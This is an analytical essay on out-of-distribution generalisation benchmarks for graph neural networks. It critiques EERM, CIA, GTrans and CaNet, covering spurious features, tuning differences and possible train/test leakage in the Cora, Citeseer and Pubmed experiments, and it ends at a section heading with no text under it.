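Wu and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ for the synthetic datasets. At $s = 1$, the minimum satisfies $2\theta_2^3 + 3\theta_2 - 1 = 0$, which gives a spurious weight of $\theta_2 \approx 0.31$. ERM gives 0.33, so the penalty has almost no effect. At $\beta = 0.2$, the smallest value in their search range, the spurious weight is still about 0.24. Reducing it to 0.1 requires $\beta \approx 0.006$.

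The weight falls slowly because the penalty grows with the fourth power of $\theta_2$ and is almost flat near zero, while the improvement in average risk from a small spurious weight is linear. Some reliance therefore remains for any positive $\beta$. These numbers assume that training has access to the true distribution of environments, but EERM has to generate its environments from one graph.

For general GNNs, Wu and colleagues state their theorems using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $z$ be the model's internal representation of a node's ego-graph. They argue that minimising the mean risk makes $z$ as informative as possible about the label, while minimising the variance reduces $I(y; e \mid z)$, the information that the environment provides about the label once $z$ is known. Under their assumptions about the data, the predictor has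 the lowest worst-case risk if this quantity is zero and $z$ is maximally informative about the label.

The weak point of the proof is that it treats the variance as an upper bound on $I(y; e \mid z)$. Wang and colleagues object that the bound is not tight, but the example with $\epsilon = \pm 1$ raises a more basic problem. ERM's risks there have zero variance, yet a prediction of 1 goes with a higher expected label when $\epsilon = -1$ than when $\epsilon = +1$, so $I(y; e \mid z)$ is positive and the variance cannot be an upper bound on it.

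### What one training environment can reveal

Data from a single environment cannot show which feature will change in the next one. To see this, take a graph without edges and a training environment with $\epsilon = 0$, and let all variables be Gaussian. There are at least two ways to produce exactly the same data:

- $x^1$ has variance 1, $y$ equals $x^1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $x^2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1.
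- $x^2$ has variance 3, $y$ equals $\tfrac{2}{3}x^2$ plus noise of variance 2/3, and $x^1$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}y$ plus noise of variance 1/2.

Both processes give $x^1$, $y$ and $x^2$ variances of 1, 2 and 3, with the same covariances. Suppose a new environment shifts whichever feature comes after the label. A model should then rely on $x^1$ and ignore $x^2$ if the first process is the true one, and do the opposite if the second is. More training data from the same environment wouldn't help, because the two processes have the same joint distribution.

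Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. They assume that some function of a node's ego-graph predicts the label equally well in every environment, and that the relation between the label and the rest of the ego-graph can change arbitrarily. These assumptions describe the kind of feature a model should find, but they aren't enough to identify that feature from a single training graph, so EERM must rely on edge editing for the missing information.

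In the linear model, edge editing cannot vary the environment effect, because every node's spurious feature contains the same $\epsilon$ and the average of a constant is the same over any set of neighbours. Editing does vary the invariant signal, because the label depends on the average of $x^1$ over the original neighbours and the edited graph has different ones. The ideal predictor, with weights (1, 0), therefore has unequal losses across the edited graphs, while a model that predicts zero everywhere has equal losses. A variance penalty on these graphs could push a model away from valid neighbourhood information.

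Edge editing may have more effect in practice, because the GCN in the EERM experiments does not normalise. Wu and colleagues allow five edge edits per node on the synthetic datasets. If all five add edges at a node with two neighbours, the environment's contribution grows from $3\epsilon$ to $8\epsilon$. This resembles a change in the size of the environment effect, although the edits also change the total contribution of $X_1$. Any benefit would depend on the spurious features having the larger effect on the sums, and it might disappear in a GCN with normalisation.

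Wang and colleagues also criticise generating environments by maximising the variance of the loss, because this need not increase the differences in spurious features between environments. Citing Chen and colleagues (2023), they say these differences are crucial for invariant learning. An edit that destroys useful information can raise the variance just as well as one that exposes a spurious correlation.

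### Neighbourhood depth as a further obstacle

Even with several true environments, a GNN has to learn more than which feature to use. It also has to learn how far away the relevant nodes are. Wang and colleagues study this with a more general version of the linear model. Let $P_e$ be the normalised adjacency matrix in environment $e$, so that multiplying by $P_e$ once corresponds to one step of message passing. Then

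$$Y^e = P_e^{\,k} X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = P_e^{\,m}\, Y^e + n_2 + \epsilon^e.$$

The label depends on invariant features up to $k$ steps away, and the spurious feature depends on labels up to $m$ steps away. The environment effect $\epsilon^e$ has a separate random value for each node. The analysed GNN has adjustable weights for a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors at each layer, so it can learn to use different depths for different features.

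Without a graph, the equations reduce to $Y = X_1 + n_1$ and $X_2 = Y + n_2 + \epsilon$. Wang and colleagues prove that IRMv1 and VREx can learn the invariant predictor in that case. Their proof for VREx considers the variance penalty without the mean risk, and one step requires $\epsilon$ to have a skewed distribution. For Gaussian $\epsilon$, which isn't skewed, the calculation above also gives zero variance only when $\theta_2 = 0$.

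On graphs, they show that both methods have multiple solutions, some with a non-zero spurious weight. Suppose that a model ignores $X_2$ but collects invariant features from $s$ steps away instead of $k$. (This $s$ is a number of steps, not the variance from earlier.) IRMv1 then requires the weight on the invariant branch to be

$$\theta_1 = \frac{(P_e^{\,k} X_1)^\top (P_e^{\,s} X_1)}{(P_e^{\,s} X_1)^\top (P_e^{\,s} X_1)}$$

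in every environment. If $s = k$, this is 1 everywhere. Otherwise it generally depends on the graph.

For example, let the true depth be 2 and the model's depth be 1, with plain averaging at each step. In one environment, the graph has two linked nodes with $X_1 = (6, 0)$. One step gives (3, 3) and a second step changes nothing, so the required weight is 1. In another environment, three nodes form a line and $X_1 = (6, 0, 0)$. One step gives (3, 2, 0) and two steps give about (2.5, 1.67, 1), so the required weight is 5/6. No single weight fits both environments, even though the model uses only the invariant feature.

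Correcting the model's depth could avoid this problem, but the two objectives may not push the model to do so. Wang and colleagues construct lower-layer parameters that give the wrong depth and whose gradients vanish whenever the top layer's do. Training can then settle on the wrong depth and a non-zero spurious weight. Their theorem for VREx lists a spurious weight of zero ($\theta_2 = 0$) as one of the solutions, but the last line of its proof calls this solution invalid. The theorem appears to be right, because $\theta_2 = 0$ satisfies its equations.

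This obstacle mostly doesn't arise in the synthetic benchmarks. Their environments share the same edges and $X_1$, so the required weight is the same in every environment even if the depth is wrong. In the 2022 recipe, the label generator and the trained GCN also have the same depth. The theorem is more relevant to benchmarks whose graph structure changes, and to real tasks where nobody knows the correct depth. Wang and colleagues note that a plain GCN cannot learn the true pattern if it has the wrong number of layers.

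### Aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues propose a penalty that compares nodes instead of average losses. Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA) takes pairs of nodes with the same label from different environments and penalises the distance between their representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CIA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\phi(i) - \phi(j)\right\|^2\right], \qquad Y_i = Y_j,\; e_i \neq e_j.$$

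Here $\phi(i)$ is the model's representation of node $i$. Two such nodes should have similar invariant features but different environment effects. Any weight on the spurious feature increases the distance between their representations, so satisfying the constraint exactly requires $\theta_2 = 0$. The constraint alone would also allow a model that gives every node the same representation. The usual prediction loss rules this out and, in Wang and colleagues' proof, leads the model to the correct depth.

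In the linear model, the environment's contribution to this penalty grows with $\theta_2^2$, compared with $\theta_2^4$ for the variance of the risk. Alignment should therefore penalize a small spurious weight more strongly than the variance penalty does. It would still leave some reliance on the spurious feature if training used a finite penalty, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, instead of a strict constraint.

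CIA needs environment labels and at least two environments. A second version, CIA-LRA (Localized Reweighting Alignment), doesn't use environment labels and compares nodes of the same class within a few steps of each other. It gives more weight to pairs that differ in which other classes their neighbours belong to, which is a proxy for a difference in spurious features. It gives less weight to pairs that differ in how many neighbours share their own class, which is a proxy for a difference in invariant features. The method also learns which edges to ignore.

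Training on a single environment requires an extra assumption of this kind. The assumption suits the planted features fairly well, because the generator computes $X_2$ from the labels around each node, so two nodes of the same class with different neighbours will usually have different spurious values. A constant environment shift cancels when the method compares two nodes in the same graph, but the penalty can still reduce the weight on $X_2$ because part of $X_2$ depends on the neighbours' labels.

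Too much alignment removes differences between nodes that the model needs for classification. When Wang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.5 on a small synthetic dataset with four classes, CIA's accuracy fell to the chance level of 25% after about 50 rounds of training. At round 50, the variance of the invariant representations within each class was 0.061 with a weight of 0.05 but only 0.011 with a weight of 0.5. Restricting CIA to pairs of neighbouring nodes raised its accuracy under concept shift at round 200 from 25.3% to 35.4%.

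On their toy dataset with spurious correlations between node features and labels, Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies in a new environment:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 33.6% |
| VREx | 33.9% |
| IRM | 34.9% |
| CIA | 37.0% |
| CIA-LRA | 39.1% |

The order agrees with their theory, but all five accuracies are low. Each node in the four-class dataset has two invariant and two spurious features. The invariant pair is centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) or (1, −1), depending on the class, with noise of variance 1 in each direction. Choosing the nearest centre using only a node's own invariant features would give an accuracy of about 71%. The one-layer GCN also mixes in neighbours' features, which could lower the achievable accuracy considerably if the random graph links nodes regardless of class. The paper doesn't report X1-only accuracy for the GCN, so it is unclear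 how much of the shortfall comes from the spurious features.

The dataset contains both concept shift and covariate shift, and the paper doesn't specify which one these accuracies refer to. Under concept shift, the spurious pair is centred three times as far from the origin as the invariant pair, and the class at each corner changes between environments. No class has the same corner in the test environment as it had in either training environment. A model that classified nodes by their own spurious features alone would therefore have a test accuracy close to zero, well below chance. Under covariate shift, the spurious features don't depend on the class, so a model gains nothing by using them. An accuracy of 33.6% for ERM would be evidence of only partial reliance on the spurious features under concept shift, and would provide little evidence about reliance on a spurious correlation under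 covariate shift.

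## Test accuracy when a random network supplies the labels

In the synthetic-label version, a model that has only partly learned the labelling rule may still use the spurious features, which would give EERM something to correct. Published results on Cora and Amazon-Photo differ on whether EERM helps. Wu and colleagues found it more accurate than ERM on both datasets, but in a later re-run EERM was less accurate than ERM on Cora with all four types of GNN.

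### The original experiment

Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN with 32 hidden units on one graph and tested it on eight graphs with new environment numbers. They did this 20 times with each training method. Each run lasted a fixed number of epochs, and the reported test accuracy came from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. EERM did better than ERM on both datasets. The paper shows the test accuracies in plots instead of tables, so readers can judge the direction of the difference more reliably than its size.

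This experiment used a GCN both to generate the data and as the model being trained. Wu and colleagues then generated new data with SGC and with GAT, still training a GCN, and EERM was ahead each time. Its advantage therefore did not depend on one type of generator, but it could have depended on the type of model being trained.

Accuracy varied much more on Cora than on Photo, both between runs on the same test graph and between test graphs. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because neighbours' features are informative in Cora but add almost nothing in Photo. A model for Cora has to rely more on message passing, which mixes the features of several nodes and makes the invariant ones harder to tell from the spurious ones.

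This explanation fits the real labels better than the generated ones, because the random GCN computes every label from a node's neighbourhood, so neighbours' features matter in both Photo and Cora. Node degree is another possible cause. The average node has about 31 neighbours in Photo and about 4 in Cora, and averaging over more neighbours removes more of the differences between nearby nodes. Photo's labels may therefore vary less from node to node, which would make them easier to learn. Very unequal class sizes could also keep accuracy steady. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

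### A re-run with four types of GNN

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, evaluated their method, GTrans, on the same datasets. They trained a GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GPRGNN with ten random seeds each. Their GCN normalises the adjacency matrix, unlike the one in the original experiments.

GTrans was compared with ERM, EERM, DropEdge and Tent. DropEdge removes random edges during training. Tent adapts a trained model to each test graph by adjusting its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the output of each hidden unit. Because Tent has no test labels, it chooses adjustments that make the model's predictions more confident.

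GTrans, which also works without labels, keeps the trained model fixed and changes the features and edges of the test graph. Its objective favors changes that keep a node's representation similar when some edges are dropped at random, but different from one computed after shuffling the features among nodes. GTrans follows the gradient of this objective for five or ten rounds and changes at most 5% of the edges.

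The table gives the percentage of nodes classified correctly, averaged over the eight test graphs.

| Dataset | GNN | ERM | EERM | DropEdge | Tent | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 91.59 | 87.21 | 81.01 | 91.87 | 94.66 |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 99.67 | 98.77 | 95.85 | 99.80 | 99.45 |
| Cora | GAT | 94.81 | 85.00 | 76.91 | 95.91 | 96.37 |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 93.00 | 88.82 | 79.27 | – | 93.05 |
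| Photo | GCN | 93.79 | 94.05 | 92.11 | 94.03 | 94.13 |
| Photo | GraphSAGE | 95.09 | 95.57 | 92.61 | 95.72 | 96.91 |
| Photo | GAT | 96.30 | 95.57 | 90.70 | 95.99 | 96.67 |
| Photo | GPRGNN | 91.87 | 90.78 | 88.81 | – | 91.93 |

Tent has no results for GPRGNN, which has no batch-normalisation layers.

On Cora, EERM scores below ERM by 4.4 points with the GCN, 0.9 with GraphSAGE, 9.8 with GAT and 4.2 with GPRGNN. The GCN difference is large compared with the variation between seeds, which is 1.44 points for ERM and 0.53 for EERM. On Photo, EERM scores slightly above ERM with the GCN and GraphSAGE and slightly below it with GAT and GPRGNN. The GCN difference on Photo is 0.26 points, well within the variation between seeds. All the seeds use the same released datasets, so this variation does not include differences between random generators.

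On Cora, GraphSAGE with ordinary training (ERM) misclassifies 0.33% of the nodes, or about 9 of 2,703, so no method could raise its accuracy by more than a third of a point. Adding GTrans lowers its accuracy slightly. Replacing the GCN with GraphSAGE raises ERM's accuracy by 8.1 points, whereas adding GTrans to the GCN raises it by 3.1.

GTrans and Tent also have an advantage over ERM and EERM, because they use each test graph before classifying its nodes. Jin and colleagues tried three other methods that use the unlabelled test graphs during training. With a GCN, the best of them, SR-GNN, reached 94.08% on Cora and 94.64% on Photo. These accuracies are about the same as GTrans's, but the one on Cora is well below that of GraphSAGE with ERM, which uses no test data.

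Tent improved the GCN by only 0.3 points on Cora and 0.2 on Photo. A batch-normalisation layer adds the same offset to a hidden unit at every node, so changing these offsets could undo a constant shift in each hidden unit caused by a new environment. Tent's small gains mean that either such shifts cause few of the GCN's errors, or increasing the model's confidence is a poor way to find the right offsets.

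The size of the shift probably doesn't explain why accuracy varied more on Cora in the original experiment. Jin and colleagues measured how much the GCN's hidden representations on each test graph differ from those on the training graph, using the central moment discrepancy, a distance based on means, variances and higher moments. This distance ranged from 4.2 to 6.3 on Cora and from 2.8 to 6.6 on Photo, so the shifts are similar in size but vary more on Photo, at least for a GCN with normalisation.

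### Why EERM might lower accuracy on Cora

EERM edits edges but keeps the labels, so labels that a random GNN computed from the original edges may not match the edited graph. Suppose the GNN assigns class A when the average value of a node and its neighbours exceeds 1. A node with the value 6 and three neighbours with the value 0 has an average of 1.5, so its label is A. If EERM adds edges to five more nodes with the value 0, the average falls to 0.67 and the GNN would now give class B, but EERM still trains the model to predict A.

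Reducing the variance penalty doesn't remove this problem. EERM also calculates its average loss on edited graphs, so a large $\beta$ brings it closer to ordinary training on those graphs rather than the original.

The DropEdge results support this explanation, since DropEdge also changes edges without changing labels but has no variance penalty. On Cora, its accuracy is below ERM's by 3.8 points with GraphSAGE, 10.6 with the GCN, 13.7 with GPRGNN and 17.9 with GAT. Both DropEdge and EERM lower accuracy least with GraphSAGE and most with GAT. GraphSAGE plausibly loses least because it has separate weights for a node's own features, which edge changes leave intact in the first layer.

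The difference between the datasets also fits this explanation. In the original settings, EERM makes five edits per node, which is more than the average node's number of neighbours in Cora but only about a sixth of that number in Photo. DropEdge also lowers accuracy less on Photo, by between 1.7 and 5.6 points.

Missing normalisation might explain why EERM did better than ERM on Cora in the original experiment, which edge editing alone can't explain. Without normalisation, adding edges has some of the same effect as changing the environment. The model could then learn to depend less on the spurious features, and this benefit might outweigh the damage to the labelling rule. With normalisation, most of the benefit would disappear but the damage would remain.

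### Normalisation and tuning

The two GCN experiments don't isolate the effect of normalisation, because their training settings also differ. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for the GCN on these datasets, and Jin and colleagues used 0.001. A clean test would train the same GCN with and without normalisation, using both ERM and EERM, and tune the settings separately for each of the four combinations.

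Normalisation of the GCN also can't be the whole explanation, since EERM does worst on Cora with GAT. GAT's attention weights sum to 1 at each node, so its message passing was already normalised. The original experiment has no GAT results on these datasets for comparison, because Wu and colleagues used GAT there only to generate data.

Tuning could have favoured EERM in the original experiment. Wu and colleagues searched over five learning rates for the GNN. EERM has four more settings: the learning rate of the edge editors, $\beta$, the number of edits per node and the number of editor updates per training step. The listed values give 600 combinations for EERM and 5 for ERM. A larger search has more chances to find a model that happens to do well on the validation graph. Some of that gain would probably carry over to the test graphs, which share the validation graph's nodes and labels.

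Tuning may have put EERM at a disadvantage in the re-run. Jin and colleagues followed the original paper's instructions for EERM, but that paper's settings for these two datasets cover only a GCN without normalisation. Good settings for GAT or GPRGNN may be quite different.

Jin and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the proportion of edges that DropEdge removes. The range they searched included zero, at which DropEdge is the same as ERM. Good tuning should therefore have made DropEdge roughly match or beat ERM, but on Cora DropEdge was far worse with three of the four GNNs. Either accuracy on the validation graph didn't predict accuracy on the test graphs well, or the search didn't find the best setting. Both problems could also affect EERM.

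### Why GraphSAGE makes so few errors

GraphSAGE has separate weights for a paper's own words and for those of the papers it cites, so it can rely more on the paper's own words. This makes individual papers easier to identify, and on these test graphs identifying a paper is enough to classify it. GraphSAGE's 99.67% accuracy on Cora could therefore come from memorisation as well as from learning the rule.

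Memorisation would also help to explain why GraphSAGE is less dominant on Photo, where GAT beats it under ERM. Photo has almost three times as many nodes, but GraphSAGE has the same 32 hidden units to store information about them. If GraphSAGE has mostly memorised the nodes, its accuracy should fall sharply on nodes whose labels are withheld during training.

Another possible explanation is the total weight of the messages each node receives. In GAT, and in GraphSAGE when it averages over neighbours, the weights on incoming messages sum to 1, so a constant shift in the spurious features stays constant across nodes. A GCN makes the shift uneven, and GPRGNN uses similar weights to a GCN over ten steps. Under ERM, GraphSAGE and GAT are more accurate than the GCN and GPRGNN on both datasets. But the four models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause, and the random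 generator may already have made the shift uneven.

On Cora, the GCN has the lowest ERM accuracy of the four models, even though the labels come from another GCN. It might have been expected to have an advantage because it can represent the labelling rule exactly. The low accuracy could be a result of restoring the normalisation. If the label generator lacked it too, the original GCN matched the generator and the corrected one doesn't. Wu and colleagues varied the generator but trained only GCNs, while Jin and colleagues varied the trained model on fixed datasets. Training every type of GNN on data from every type of generator would show whether a match helps.

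Without X1-only accuracy for comparison, it is unclear how many of the GCN's errors come from the spurious features and how many come from not fully learning the labelling rule.

Some of the generated classes in Cora may also be very small. For one Cora graph, Jin and colleagues list how much the average representation of each class changes after random edge removal. They give nine values, although the dataset nominally has ten classes, and one of the nine is zero. One class may have no nodes and another only a few, which would make accuracies above 90% less impressive.

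### Results from 2025 and 2026

EERM again outperforms ERM in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025), which uses both datasets with a two-layer GCN and five runs. GRM, the method the paper introduces, generates a subgraph meant to contain only invariant information and classifies each node from it. The paper reports average accuracy over the eight test graphs and accuracy on the worst one.

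| Method | Cora, average | Cora, worst | Photo, average | Photo, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.2% | 65.0% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| EERM | 70.5% | 68.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| MMD | 75.8% | 52.4% | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| GRM | 81.2% | 74.2% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

EERM's advantage is larger on the worst graph than on average, especially on Photo, where it is 6.4 points compared with 3.2. This is expected, because EERM penalises uneven losses.

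The 2025 paper's ERM accuracy on Cora is 23 points below that of Jin and colleagues, although both papers used two-layer GCNs on what appears to be the same benchmark. This difference is about ten times the gap between ERM and EERM in the 2025 paper. A GCN without normalisation, different training settings or a newly generated dataset could each contribute. Until someone identifies the cause, neither paper's ranking of the two methods on Cora should count as a general result.

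ERM's accuracy on its worst Cora graph is also only 3.2 points below its average, so most of its errors don't depend on one particular environment number. Reliance on the spurious features could produce this pattern if all eight environments were similarly far from the training environment. A failure to learn the labelling rule could also produce it, because that would lower accuracy on every graph by about the same amount.

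The choice between average and worst accuracy can reverse a ranking. MMD trains a model to produce similar distributions of representations across environments. It needs several training environments, so the 2025 experiment used the ones that EERM generates. On Cora, MMD's accuracy is 5.3 points higher than EERM's on average but 15.6 points lower on the worst graph. Jin and colleagues rank the methods by average accuracy, although accuracy on the worst graph is more relevant to this research's stated aim of low worst-case risk.

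*Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* also varies the proportion of spurious features in a modified Cora dataset called Cora-Mix. Accuracy falls for every method as the proportion rises, particularly steeply between 0 and 0.1. GRM is more accurate than the other methods throughout, most clearly at proportions of 0.5 to 0.9. The result at zero shows each method's accuracy without the planted features, which gives a baseline that a single ranking lacks.

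*SCL-GNN* (2026) also adds spurious features to Cora, as well as to Pubmed, and includes EERM as a baseline. But it builds its data differently, using two sets of spurious features to create a shift between ID and OOD subsets, so its results can't show whether EERM beats ERM on the 2022 datasets.

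## Experiments that keep the real labels

A paper's words and citations don't fully determine its subject, so spurious features can help a model more when a benchmark keeps the real labels. Wu, Nie and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024). Their method, CaNet, classified 89% to 97% of nodes correctly in new environments, compared with 74% to 81% for ordinary training with a GCN. Some of this accuracy may come from label information in $X_2$, and some from papers that appear in both the training and test data.

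### Three environments for training and three for testing

The benchmark contains six copies of each citation network that differ only in $X_2$. A random GCN computes $X_2$ from the real labels and the copy's number. Copies 1 to 3 are in-distribution and copies 4 to 6 are out-of-distribution.

| | Synthetic-label version (2022) | Original-label version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Output of a random GNN | Real subjects of the papers |
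| Training data | One graph | 50% of the nodes in three graphs |
| Validation data | One graph from another environment | 25% of the nodes in the same three graphs |
| ID test data | – | The remaining 25% of those nodes |
| OOD test data | Eight graphs | Three graphs |

Validation data now come from the training environments, which makes the test harder and more realistic. *CaNet*'s run script reports one pooled accuracy for the three OOD graphs, so the published results don't show how a method does in its worst environment.

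As the linear model predicts for noisy labels, ERM should put some weight on $X_2$ here even with unlimited data.

In the released code, the constant shifts that separate the three training environments span at most two directions, and the test environments can shift $X_2$ in up to three more. This limits how much having three environments should help methods such as IRM. A model that uses $X_2$ only in directions that don't vary during training appears perfectly invariant under IRM's criterion but can still fail on the test graphs.

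### How CaNet works

CaNet is based on the idea that an unobserved environment influences both a node's surroundings and its label. Wu, Nie and colleagues give the example of a university's social network, where having young friends goes together with liking basketball because both are common among students. The correlation would not hold on LinkedIn. To remove the environment's influence, they want to average the predictions over environments with fixed weights $p_0(e)$:

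$$p(\hat{Y} \mid do(G)) = \sum_e p(\hat{Y} \mid G, e)\, p_0(e).$$

$G$ is the node's ego-graph, and $do(G)$ means setting it from outside, so that it carries no information about the environment.

The method doesn't use the real environment numbers. At each layer, a small estimator converts node $u$'s current vector $z_u$ into $K$ weights $e_{u,1}, \ldots, e_{u,K}$ that sum to 1. These weights represent the node's inferred environment, and they determine how much each of $K$ "expert" branches contributes to the next vector:

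$$z_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{u,k}^{(l)} \left[\sum_{v \sim u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\, W_D^{(l,k)} z_v^{(l)} + W_S^{(l,k)} z_u^{(l)}\right]\right).$$

Here $v \sim u$ means $v$ is a neighbour of $u$. Each branch has its own matrices, $W_D$ for the neighbours and $W_S$ for the node itself. The GAT version replaces the fixed neighbour weights with learned attention. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty that pushes the $K$ weights towards equality, so that the inferred environment depends less on the ego-graph.

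If the penalty made the weights exactly equal, the branches would merge into one ordinary layer whose matrices are the averages of theirs. A weak penalty lets the branches specialise. They might, for example, recognise a training environment from its constant shift and read the label from $X_2$ accordingly. The paper doesn't discuss this, but the loss doesn't distinguish $X_1$ from $X_2$, so CaNet could succeed in training without learning to ignore $X_2$.

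### Results on the three citation networks

The table gives OOD accuracy followed by ID accuracy, in percent, averaged over five runs. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples. EERM ran out of memory on Pubmed.

| GNN | Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ERM | 74.30 / 94.83 | 74.93 / 85.76 | 81.36 / 92.76 |
| GCN | IRM | 74.19 / 94.88 | 75.34 / 85.34 | 81.14 / 92.80 |
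| GCN | Mixup | 92.77 / 94.84 | 77.28 / 85.00 | 79.76 / 92.68 |
| GCN | SR-GNN | 81.91 / 95.09 | 76.10 / 85.84 | 84.75 / 93.52 |
| GCN | EERM | 83.00 / 89.17 | 74.76 / 83.81 | – |
| GCN | CaNet | 96.12 / 97.87 | 94.57 / 95.18 | 88.82 / 97.37 |
| GAT | ERM | 91.10 / 95.57 | 82.60 / 89.02 | 84.80 / 93.98 |
| GAT | IRM | 91.63 / 95.72 | 82.73 / 89.11 | 84.95 / 93.89 |
| GAT | Mixup | 92.94 / 94.66 | 82.77 / 89.05 | 81.58 / 92.79 |
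| GAT | SR-GNN | 91.77 / 95.36 | 82.72 / 89.10 | 83.40 / 93.21 |
| GAT | EERM | 91.80 / 91.37 | 74.07 / 83.53 | – |
| GAT | CaNet | 97.30 / 95.94 | 95.33 / 89.57 | 89.89 / 95.04 |

A GCN trained with ERM loses 20.5 points on Cora, 10.8 on Citeseer and 11.4 on Pubmed when the environment changes, which is good evidence that it relied on $X_2$.

IRM and three other general-purpose methods (DeepCoral, DANN and GroupDRO) make almost no difference. All four stay within 1.3 points of ERM's OOD accuracy on every graph, with either type of GNN. One would expect this if the training environments don't reveal most of the directions in which $X_2$ will shift.

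Replacing the GCN with a GAT raises ERM's OOD accuracy on Cora by 16.8 points and shrinks CaNet's advantage over ERM from 21.8 points to 6.2. Mixup isn't designed to find invariant features, yet with a GCN it beats ERM by 18.5 points on Cora. It gains only 2.4 points on Citeseer and falls 1.6 points below ERM on Pubmed, so a large improvement on one graph is weak evidence that a method handles distribution shift in general.

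EERM's results are as mixed here as on the synthetic labels. It beats ERM by 8.7 points with a GCN on Cora but trails by 8.5 with a GAT on Citeseer. Its ID accuracy is lower than ERM's in all four comparisons.

CaNet also differs from ERM in architecture as well as training objective. Unlike a standard GCN, CaNet's GCN version has separate weights for a node's own vector and adds each layer's input to its output. Both features help preserve the details of an individual paper, which was also a plausible reason for GraphSAGE's high accuracy on the synthetic labels. Training CaNet's architecture with a single branch and the ordinary loss would show how much the inferred environments add, but the paper doesn't report this for the citation networks. Its one ablation on Cora removes the penalty on the branch weights, and the test set is called "OOD-Struct", although the paper describes only feature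 shifts for Cora.

CaNet's search space was larger too. The values that Wu, Nie and colleagues list give 9,216 combinations for CaNet. For the other methods they tuned only the number of layers, the hidden dimension, the dropout ratio and the learning rate, which gives 192 combinations. The difference in tuning probably can't explain a gap of 20 points, but it could contribute to the smaller gaps with a GAT.

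### Can the original features explain 95% on Citeseer?

Wu, Nie and colleagues report that CaNet's OOD accuracy on Cora and Citeseer is very close to its ID accuracy, and conclude that it handles distribution shifts effectively. This result alone doesn't show that CaNet relies on invariant features. That could be true only if $X_1$ and the citations contain enough information for such high accuracy.

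On the unmodified datasets, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly on Cora, 70.3% on Citeseer and 79.0% on Pubmed. It was trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, and more labels should help, but going from 70.3% to 95% on Citeseer would require eliminating five-sixths of the errors. The proper comparison is accuracy using only X1 on the same split as CaNet, but the CaNet paper doesn't report that accuracy. The rest of this analysis is therefore an inference from the released code and published accuracies, and it doesn't appear in any of the papers.

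CaNet's ID accuracy is the first reason for doubt. A model that stops using a predictive but unreliable feature should normally do worse in the training environments. On Colored MNIST, for example, IRM's training accuracy was 16.6 points below ERM's. But CaNet with a GCN has higher ID accuracy than ERM on all three graphs, by 9.4 points on Citeseer. Either CaNet never stopped using $X_2$, or some other gain more than makes up for any loss from ignoring it.

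### Label information in the spurious features

The generator computes $X_2$ from the real labels of all nodes, including those in the test set. A test paper's features therefore encode its own label, mixed with the labels of nearby papers. Since papers mostly cite others on the same subject, this mixing often reinforces the label.

The signal is also strong compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. With the default initial weights, each spurious feature typically differs by about 0.27 between two Cora papers of different classes, if each is surrounded only by papers of its own class and every paper in their neighbourhoods has the same number of links. Over all ten features, the distance between the two papers is more than eight times the noise's standard deviation.

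At least five of the ten directions in $X_2$ never shift in the released code, so a model that predicts the label from those can be accurate on the OOD graphs. But a model can't learn from the training data which directions these are, so whether it uses them would depend on luck or on some property of the architecture.

### Papers that appear in both training and test data

The code pools the nodes of the three ID graphs before splitting them. Cora has 2,708 papers, so the pool contains 8,124 nodes, and a single random permutation assigns 4,062 of them to the training set. The three copies of a paper can fall in different parts of the split. Each copy has a one-half chance of being in the training set, so about 87.5% of papers have at least one labelled copy there.

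Every paper appears in the OOD graphs, so 87.5% of OOD nodes are copies of papers whose labels were in the training set. The figure for the ID test set is 75%, because each test node is itself a held-out copy and only the paper's other two copies could be in training. A model that recognises papers by their original features could therefore do better on the OOD graphs than on the ID test set.

CaNet with a GAT has higher OOD than ID accuracy on Cora and Citeseer, with a gap of 5.8 points on Citeseer. Neither better use of $X_1$ nor stable label information in $X_2$ would explain this gap, because both should help at least as much in the training environments.

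A simple calculation shows that repetition could. Suppose the model classifies every repeated paper correctly and a proportion $n$ of the new ones, and that the change in $X_2$ makes no difference. Then

$$\text{ID} = 0.75 + 0.25\,n, \qquad \text{OOD} = 0.875 + 0.125\,n.$$

The reported ID accuracy determines $n$, which in turn predicts the OOD accuracy.

| CaNet with a GAT | Reported ID | Implied accuracy on new papers | Predicted OOD | Reported OOD |
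|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.9% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Citeseer | 89.6% | 58.3% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 95.0% | 80.2% | 97.5% | 89.9% |

On Cora and Citeseer, the prediction is within a point of the reported accuracy. If the published experiments used the split in the released code, CaNet could have scored its 95% on Citeseer while classifying only about 58% of new papers correctly, which is worse than Kipf and Welling's GCN did with far fewer labels. On Pubmed, the reported accuracy is 7.6 points below the prediction, so the change in $X_2$ evidently lowered accuracy there.

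Repetition explains less of the GCN results. Even if CaNet with a GCN classified every repeated paper correctly, it must have classified at least 91.5% of new papers correctly on Cora, 80.7% on Citeseer and 89.5% on Pubmed to reach its ID accuracy. Each figure is about ten points above Kipf and Welling's result. The additional labels could account for some of the difference, and label information in $X_2$ for the rest.

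### A control that would separate the explanations

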